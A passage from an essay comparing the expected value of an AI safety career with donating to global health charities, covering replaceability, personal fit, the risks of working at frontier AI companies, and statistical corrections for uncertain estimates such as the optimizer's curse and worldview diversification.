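The answers behind these means also varied widely. In 2017, a single outlier raised the senior average from $3.6 million to $7.6 million, while the median was $1 million. In 2024, the highest answer to each question was typically 100 to 1,000 times the lowest. Rethink Priorities notes that this may reflect organisations' different circumstances rather than disagreement, but respondents also told it that the questions were hard to understand. It reports means because they are better for estimating the total value of many hires, though a typical hire is worth less than the mean, sometimes far less.

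### What replaceability does to the figures

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same work if you had not taken the job. The 2024 survey measures this directly. It puts the average value of filling a junior role at $272,222, but the value of getting the first choice instead of the second at only $88,737, so the second choice would have supplied about two thirds of the value. The proportion for senior roles is almost the same.

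The donor who gives $30,000 a year would need about nine years to make up for an empty junior role, but only three to make up for the difference between the first and second choice. This comparison is rough because the question doesn't specify how long the hire stays. But a junior employee who was barely better than the runner-up might have helped the organisation more by working elsewhere and donating to it.

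But $88,737 is too low a measure of the first choice's contribution if the runner-up takes a job at another AI safety organisation, because the field still gains a person. It's about right if the runner-up gives up on the field. The last row of the table is therefore more relevant to someone deciding whether to enter the field, and the row above it to someone already in the field who is choosing between employers.

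Few of these answers concern AI safety jobs specifically. The closest come from a 2018 question about how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. At $3,000 a life, spending that much on global health would save about 830 lives. However, the leaders in the same survey rated the movement's Long-Term Future Fund about 33 times as cost-effective as its global development fund. If they assumed the $2.5 million would otherwise go to work like the Long-Term Future Fund's, they valued the recruit at the equivalent of about 28,000 lives.

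Todd's figure of 8,000 falls inside that range, but the overlap doesn't confirm the figure. The conversion from dollars to lives depends on how much good the respondents already thought AI work did, which is what was being estimated.

### Fit, career capital and the chance of getting a job

80,000 Hours doesn't want everyone to work on its top problem. It says that an amazing opportunity on a second-tier problem beats a mediocre one on a top problem, and that a great economist should look for ways to apply economics instead of retraining as a biologist.

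Personal fit matters more once you account for replaceability. Suppose you would do 100 units of good in a job and the runner-up would do 90, so you add 10. If you were a better fit and did 120, your output would rise by a fifth, but the amount you add would triple to 30. That is why 80,000 Hours said in both early surveys that organisations wouldn't pay much extra for someone only slightly better than the next candidate.

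Personal fit is hard to judge from outside the field. Neel Nanda was a mathematics undergraduate who expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. He thought academia would suit him badly and was sceptical about prioritising future generations. 80,000 Hours introduced him to researchers, he tried several internships, and he now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Because 80,000 Hours selected this success story, it is weak evidence about the average client, but it shows why trying the work can be better than guessing.

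A job can also be worth taking for the career capital it builds, meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that make someone more useful later. In the 2024 survey, respondents typically valued a hire's lifetime contribution to the community at about five times the hire's value to the organisation. If this is right, most of the good a new recruit does comes in later jobs or through other people, and a first job that teaches a lot may be better than one with more immediate impact.

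The median leader surveyed in 2018 was indifferent between one good hire now and two hires of the same ability two years later, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year. At that rate, two years of training must double what a person can contribute to be worth the delay. Respondents in 2024 valued senior staff at four to five times as much as junior staff, which would justify four or five years of preparation but not ten. 80,000 Hours strongly cautions against basing career decisions on the 41% rate, and some respondents misread the question. Still, anyone who expects AGI in the early 2030s has to weigh the benefits of training against the delay.

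Someone who pursues an AI safety career may also never get a job in the field, even if it is short of talent and many others are being rejected too. Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, explains that applicants with great credentials often lack the particular skills or background knowledge a role needs. Organisations that want more people working on a problem may also have nobody free to manage them.

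The chance of success needed to justify trying depends on the estimates above. Suppose a donor who spends a year trying to enter the field gives up a fortieth of a career's donations, which would have saved 10 lives. If an AI career saves 8,000 lives, a chance of success above about 0.13% makes the attempt worthwhile. If it saves 800, the threshold is about 2.4%, and it rises to 11% for someone who spends five years trying. If it saves 240 or fewer, even certain success is worse than donating. Short attempts with a job to fall back on are worthwhile under a much wider range of assumptions than staking a career on one field.

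### Could a safety career do harm?

Work meant to make AI safer can also bring dangerous systems closer. The expected value calculation therefore has to include negative outcomes, whereas the worst outcome considered so far was wasted effort. Suppose a career will either save 800 lives or lead to 800 deaths. Its expected value matches the donor's 400 lives saved only if the chance of the good outcome is 75%. With 8,000 lives at stake either way, a 52.5% chance is enough, so a cautious person and a strict maximiser of expected value could easily disagree about whether to take the job.

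People in EA argue about this most when the job is at a company building the most advanced AI. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) answers "it's complicated". It favours roles in safety research, information security and some kinds of governance, partly because insiders can use stronger models and more computing power. It advises against most other roles, including marketing, human resources and work on more powerful models, unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leadership. Those jobs mainly speed up AI development, which leaves less time to make it safe.

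Safety research can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still lowers risk overall, but says that people disagree sharply about which research does.

Some critics think the advice is far too permissive. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* objects that 80,000 Hours advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them apparently in lobbying or engineering support, without warning applicants about the companies' conduct. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* accuses OpenAI of manipulation and recklessness, but says the case against advertising Anthropic's jobs is less clear. 80,000 Hours replied that listing a job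 doesn't endorse the employer, and that it had narrowed its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work.

80,000 Hours thinks applicants have a weak argument when they justify taking a harmful job by saying that someone else would do it anyway. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up, and so do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries also suggest that AI companies are short of talent. Anyone who discounts the harm they would do because they could be replaced must also discount the good they would do in a safety role, since that role has a runner-up too.

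An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours makes a better argument, that one more person working on AI capabilities adds little because so many already do. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only about 1/6,000 to the effort. What that person learns could matter much more to a small field like AI safety. Effective altruists favour neglected problems for the same reason, that an extra person makes less difference in a crowded field, but here the reasoning is applied to harm. The argument is weaker for exceptionally able people, whom the safety field most wants, because their effect on capabilities would be well above average. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical work, but doesn't rule it out.

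Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude, concedes much of the critics' case. Carlsmith gives a double-digit probability that AI will destroy humanity's future, and sees a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important role in such a disaster. Carlsmith still thinks the company is probably good for the world, because a safety-minded developer can set good industry practices, share evidence of danger and support regulation. The decision to join didn't depend on this view, since one person's work can do good inside an institution that does harm overall.

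Those who want to halt frontier development say that safety-minded people should push for a halt from outside because the companies will resist it. Carlsmith supports restraint but thinks that many versions of it only give someone time to work out how to make AI safe. Some also complain that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety-minded people, and Carlsmith accepts making this problem worse. A recruit who would have been more useful in government adds less than the average 8,000-life estimate suggests.

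*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) extends the criticism to the whole movement. 80,000 Hours discloses in its own advice that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This tie is a reason to check the advice carefully, although 80,000 Hours discourages readers from taking most jobs at these companies in the same article.

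Employees have a more direct conflict of interest, because concluding that their work is harmful could cost them their salary and shares. Until 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people who take these jobs to keep savings and friends outside the company and to be ready to quit. Some employees do leave, such as Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over fears of extinction (Goertzel, 2026, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*). 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

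## Model uncertainty and made-up numbers

The estimate of 8,000 lives per AI career depends on guesses about how many people it takes to lower the risk and by how much. The donor's cost of $3,000 per life rests on much better evidence. Since at least 2011, people in and around EA have argued over whether to compare the two as if they were equally reliable. Some critics want a statistical correction. Others raise the deeper problem of model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a calculation has the right structure, as well as the right numbers.

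### Shrinking an estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued that a rough estimate of a charity's enormous impact should move a donor only slightly from their prior, which is what they would have expected before seeing the estimate. By Karnofsky's analogy, a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not as good as one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, because three reviews are weak evidence and most restaurants are not that good.

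Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and an estimate *x* has a normally distributed error with standard deviation *e*. Then

adjusted estimate = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²).

This is a weighted average in which the less certain number gets less weight. With a prior mean of 1 and standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5.5. An estimate of 100 with an error of 100 shrinks to about 1.01, so the option with the higher initial estimate now ranks lower.

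The usual way to be cautious about an estimate is to assume, say, a 99.99% chance that it is worthless and still act on the remaining 0.01%, which is enough if the claimed benefit is large enough. In Karnofsky's model, by contrast, bigger claims eventually count for less if the error is as large as the estimate itself. With a prior mean of 0, a claim of *X* is adjusted to *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is about 0.1 when *X* is 10 and 0.01 when *X* is 100.

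That result depends heavily on the bell-curve prior. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* points out that a normal prior makes a value ten standard deviations above the mean about 10²² times less likely than the mean. Such a prior almost rules out extraordinary charities before any evidence is considered. If charities differ by factors of ten, it makes more sense to assume that the logarithm of their value follows a bell curve.

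| Prior | Estimate | Typical error | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Log-normal: median 1, spread of a factor of 10 | 100 | A factor of 10 | 10 | 38 |
| Log-normal: median 1, spread of a factor of 10 | 100 | A factor of 100 | 2.5 | 21 |

Expected value uses the mean, which is higher than the median because the small chance of a huge benefit pulls it up. The log-normal prior itself has a mean of about 14, so the last estimate is barely higher than the expected value of an option nobody has studied. There is little evidence about which prior is right. *On priors* finds that published estimates for health programmes look roughly log-normal, but the sample is small and leaves out every other cause.

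The same formula can be used to estimate how far to discount AI's lead. If the prior is centred on two causes being equally good, and the estimate's error is as wide as the prior on a logarithmic scale, a 10,000-fold lead shrinks to a median of 100-fold. If the error is twice as wide as the prior, the lead shrinks to about sixfold. So 80,000 Hours has good statistical reason not to believe the 10,000-fold differences that its scores can produce. But it hasn't published a prior or an error range, so the size of its discount is a judgement. Todd's claim that AI work is 100 times as effective as the best global health work already includes some discount for extreme estimates, so applying the full correction to it would discount for the same uncertainty twice.

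### The option that looks best

When options are ranked by estimated value, the top estimate is probably too high, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, cited in the reference entry *Optimizer’s curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

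If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the curse leads to disappointment but not to a bad choice, because the top estimate is still the best bet, as Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) explains. The choice goes wrong when some estimates are much less certain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects came from the same distribution. Half were speculative, with four times the error in their estimates. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, but it usually wasn't the best charity. A donor who ignored the speculative half saved nearly twice as many lives as one who followed the ranking.

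Smith and Winkler's solution is the same kind of shrinkage that Karnofsky proposed. In titotal's simulation, the donor picks correctly about 75% of the time after multiplying the well-grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. This works because titotal knew how much the charities really differed and how large the errors were, but nobody knows either figure for existential risks.

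titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*, tried guessing them. The model has 100 possible threats, most with a tiny chance of causing extinction, and an evaluator whose estimates are typically wrong by a factor of up to 100. The median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000-fold. In one run, the evaluator put the top threat at 6.64% when its true probability was 0.00002%.

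The result is very sensitive to the size of the errors. If the distribution of threats were the same but estimates were typically off by a factor of three, the median overestimate would be only about fourfold. Correcting for that would reduce a 10% AI risk to 2.5%, and on the illustrative scores AI work would still save about six times as many present lives per dollar as the charity. A 60,000-fold correction would reduce the risk to one in 600,000, and AI work would then save fewer present lives per dollar than the charity.

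The model also assumes that an evaluator estimates each threat only once. Researchers have studied AI for years, so they have had time to find early mistakes, except any they all shared. I would therefore not apply the 60,000-fold figure to AI, but it shows how much depends on the accuracy of the original judgements.

GiveWell tries to correct for the optimiser's curse by reducing doubtful estimates before they enter its models. Adam Salisbury, a GiveWell researcher, says it multiplies the main study's estimate of how deworming affects adult income by 0.13, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large. He concedes that GiveWell can't tell whether such adjustments bring it closer to the truth, and that they don't help if a model has the wrong structure. Adjusting estimates of AI risk is even harder because there is no trial result to start from.

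### When the prior is a guess

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that statistical correction works for an organisation with long records of predictions and outcomes. Without those records, the prior used to correct an estimate is itself a guess, so the correction only looks rigorous. The analyst tries to estimate the chance of whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) within a lifetime, thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000. An expected value calculation would treat that compromise the same way as the known odds of a coin toss.

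Karnofsky partly agrees. He wrote in 2011 that people can rarely make the correction formally, and that he preferred to openly present an intuition as one. The analyst replies that this is ordinary good judgement and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound more exact than it is.

The standard answer to this scepticism is that people have to act anyway. Someone who chooses global health over AI is behaving as if AI work were less valuable, whether or not they write down a probability. That's true, but it doesn't mean they must choose by multiplying probabilities. They could prefer options that look good under several different models, or ones where they will find out whether the work succeeded. The analyst recommends both.

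### One chain of estimates or many perspectives

GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) develops this alternative. In sequence thinking, a person makes a best guess at each step of one model and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, they look at a decision from several perspectives and limit the weight of any uncertain perspective, however large the benefit it implies.

Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, leaving a quarter of it, and cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, leaving 1/8,000 of it. Even after these discounts, space wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine estimate. A cluster thinker would treat the space estimate as one weak point in favour of the space charity, and would probably choose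 vaccines because they have stronger evidence and a better track record.

One argument for cluster thinking is that a single missing step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Another is that successful forecasters combine several models. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because combining forecasts doesn't limit the influence of an extreme one. If a model with a 10% weight puts the benefit at 10,000, it adds 1,000 to the weighted average and will usually determine the decision. Cluster thinking needs a separate rule to limit such a model's influence, and Karnofsky doesn't say exactly where the limit should be.

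Cluster thinking does not automatically count against AI. By 2014 Karnofsky had come to take the EA case about catastrophic risks much more seriously, after finding that its supporters had researched it more thoroughly than their simple arguments suggested. Under cluster thinking, better evidence for a 5% risk can matter more than raising the estimate to 10%.

### Attitudes to risk and the length of the future

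Rethink Priorities examined two other assumptions in its 2023 work on causes and uncertainty: that people should be neutral about risk, and that preventing extinction secures a vast future. It found that risk aversion can favour opposite causes, depending on what someone wants to avoid.

People who most want to avoid the worst outcomes have extra reason to prevent extinction, while those who most want to avoid achieving nothing have reason to prefer global health, where a donor can be fairly sure of saving somebody. People who dislike acting on poorly known probabilities will also tend to avoid AI risk work. Rethink Priorities' project therefore doesn't give a single ranking of causes for cautious people. Its model for comparing causes also has a gap, since titotal looked for a discussion of the optimizer's curse in it and found none.

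David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that lowering existential risk now does much less good if high risks persist afterwards, because people saved from extinction this century may face it again in the next. He discusses his doubts about existential risk estimates in Bio(un)ethical's *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*.

In the simplest version, every century that humanity survives is equally valuable and later centuries all carry the same risk *r*. Surviving this century is then worth 1/*r* centuries on average, including this one. The table shows the value of lowering this century's risk by one percentage point.

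| Risk in each later century | Expected gain, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 100 |
| None, for a million centuries | 10,000 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 100,000, even though the work done today is the same. Rethink Priorities extended this kind of model to futures that grow in value and risks that change over time, and also found differences of many orders of magnitude.

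If the risk is the same in every century, removing a given share of this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. There is more to remove from a 10% risk than from a 0.38% risk, but the expected future is also shorter, and the two effects cancel. Removing 1% of this century's risk is worth a hundredth of a century in both cases. With 8 billion lives in each century, that comes to 80 million lives, or 8,000 for each of 10,000 workers. This happens to equal Todd's figure, which counted only present people but assumed a much larger fall in risk.

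Thorstad's argument therefore removes the astronomical stakes without necessarily making AI a lower priority than global health. On these assumptions, an AI worker still does 20 times as much good as the donor who saves 400 lives, if future lives count fully and AI accounts for all of the risk. Those who think the stakes are larger say that this is an unusually dangerous period for humanity, and that well-controlled AI could make later centuries much safer. Thorstad thinks this is implausible without stronger evidence than they have given. Nobody can observe those centuries, so 80,000 Hours has a stronger case when it argues that AI would rank highly even without counting future generations.

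### Why write the guesses down?

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the 2011 GiveWell blog post, objected that Karnofsky had found a fault in badly calculated expected values, not in the goal of maximising expected value. Amodei replied that the practical problem was more general, because even if expected value is the right goal, calculating it explicitly can be like explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. Amodei also found the language of probabilities dangerously seductive, because people forget their caveats once they see a number.

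Still, a written guess is easier to criticise than an impression. Anyone who doubts Wiblin's 1% guess for solvability can replace it with 0.1%, which cuts the estimated value of the work tenfold. Two people who both call AI safety "fairly tractable" could disagree by that much without noticing. Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for final decisions, but he wrote in 2014 that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses had probably helped more by exposing questions for debate than by ranking charities.

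Criticism can do only so much to correct an estimate when nobody can check the outcome. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* cites a talk in which Anna Salamon estimated that AI risk research saved eight present lives per dollar. The illustrative scores, with $1 billion a year already going to the problem, imply one life for about $125, or a thousandth as many lives per dollar. Growth in spending may explain much of the fall, but no results exist to show how much came from growth and how much from a mistake in the original estimate.

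80,000 Hours' rule for reading its scores is more cautious than its headline comparisons. On the illustrative scores, AI is 24 times ahead of a good charity per dollar, but the rule counts this as close to a tie because the gap is less than 4 points.

### Is this a bet on a tiny probability?

Some arguments for reducing existential risk hold even if the effort has only a tiny chance of success. If the future is large enough, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving it can outweigh any number of lives saved today. Philosophers call the willingness to accept all such trades fanaticism. The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm a vast number of people if refused. No matter how unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

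The case for treating AI as a problem doesn't depend on this. Most of the survey estimates are several percent, and even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 1 in 260. Governments and households routinely prepare for less likely disasters.

If 10,000 people lower the risk by one percentage point, each has on average a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. If they all ignored chances that small, none would see a reason to join, and the one-point reduction would be lost, along with 80 million expected lives. Voters in a large election are in a similar position, and few people think voting is a form of Pascal's mugging.

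This defence works only if the group's effect is real and people can sensibly divide it. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity assessments wrongly assume benefits rise smoothly with resources. If AI safety needs 10,000 people to achieve anything and will only ever attract 5,000, the next person achieves nothing. If nobody knows where the threshold is, averaging over the possibilities is still reasonable, as it was in Cotton-Barratt's model of research, but a person needs some grounds for thinking the field could plausibly reach the threshold.

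Small probabilities become more troubling when combined with a vast future. Counting only present people, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worth 8,000 lives. Counting a million future generations, a chance of about one in a trillion is worth just as much. Nobody can distinguish a one-in-a-trillion chance from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, or be confident that the work won't slightly increase the risk. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the size of the future, and Karnofsky's objection applies in full.

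### Splitting resources between outlooks

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, adopted a different response, which Karnofsky called worldview diversification. It divides resources among several plausible moral and empirical outlooks instead of giving everything to the one with the highest expected value. One outlook might focus on people alive today, another on animals and a third on the distant future. GiveWell had taken a similar approach in 2014, when it considered global health, farm animals and catastrophic risks together without first deciding how much each kind of being or future mattered.

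Diversifying can prevent an outlook with a small weight from determining the whole budget. At the superforecasters' 0.38% risk, $100,000 saves about 30 present lives through AI work and 33 through the charity, on the spending measure. If future generations count fully and the risk persists at that level, the AI figure rises to about 7,900. A funder who gives this second outlook a weight of 1% and averages the two gets 109 lives for AI against 33 for the charity, and so gives everything to AI. A funder who diversifies might instead give the second outlook a small share of the budget and leave the rest to the first.

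The shares are guesses too. If returns were constant and one option really did have the highest expected value, every dollar spent on another option would do less good. Large funders lose less by splitting their money because their returns diminish as they spend more on one cause. They also keep staff and knowledge in several fields, which makes it easier to change course if the outlook they favour turns out to be wrong.

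Although a career is hard to divide between causes, a movement can spread its people across them. 80,000 Hours can therefore concentrate on AI without requiring everyone else to do so, as long as other organisations advise people who want to work on global health or animal welfare.
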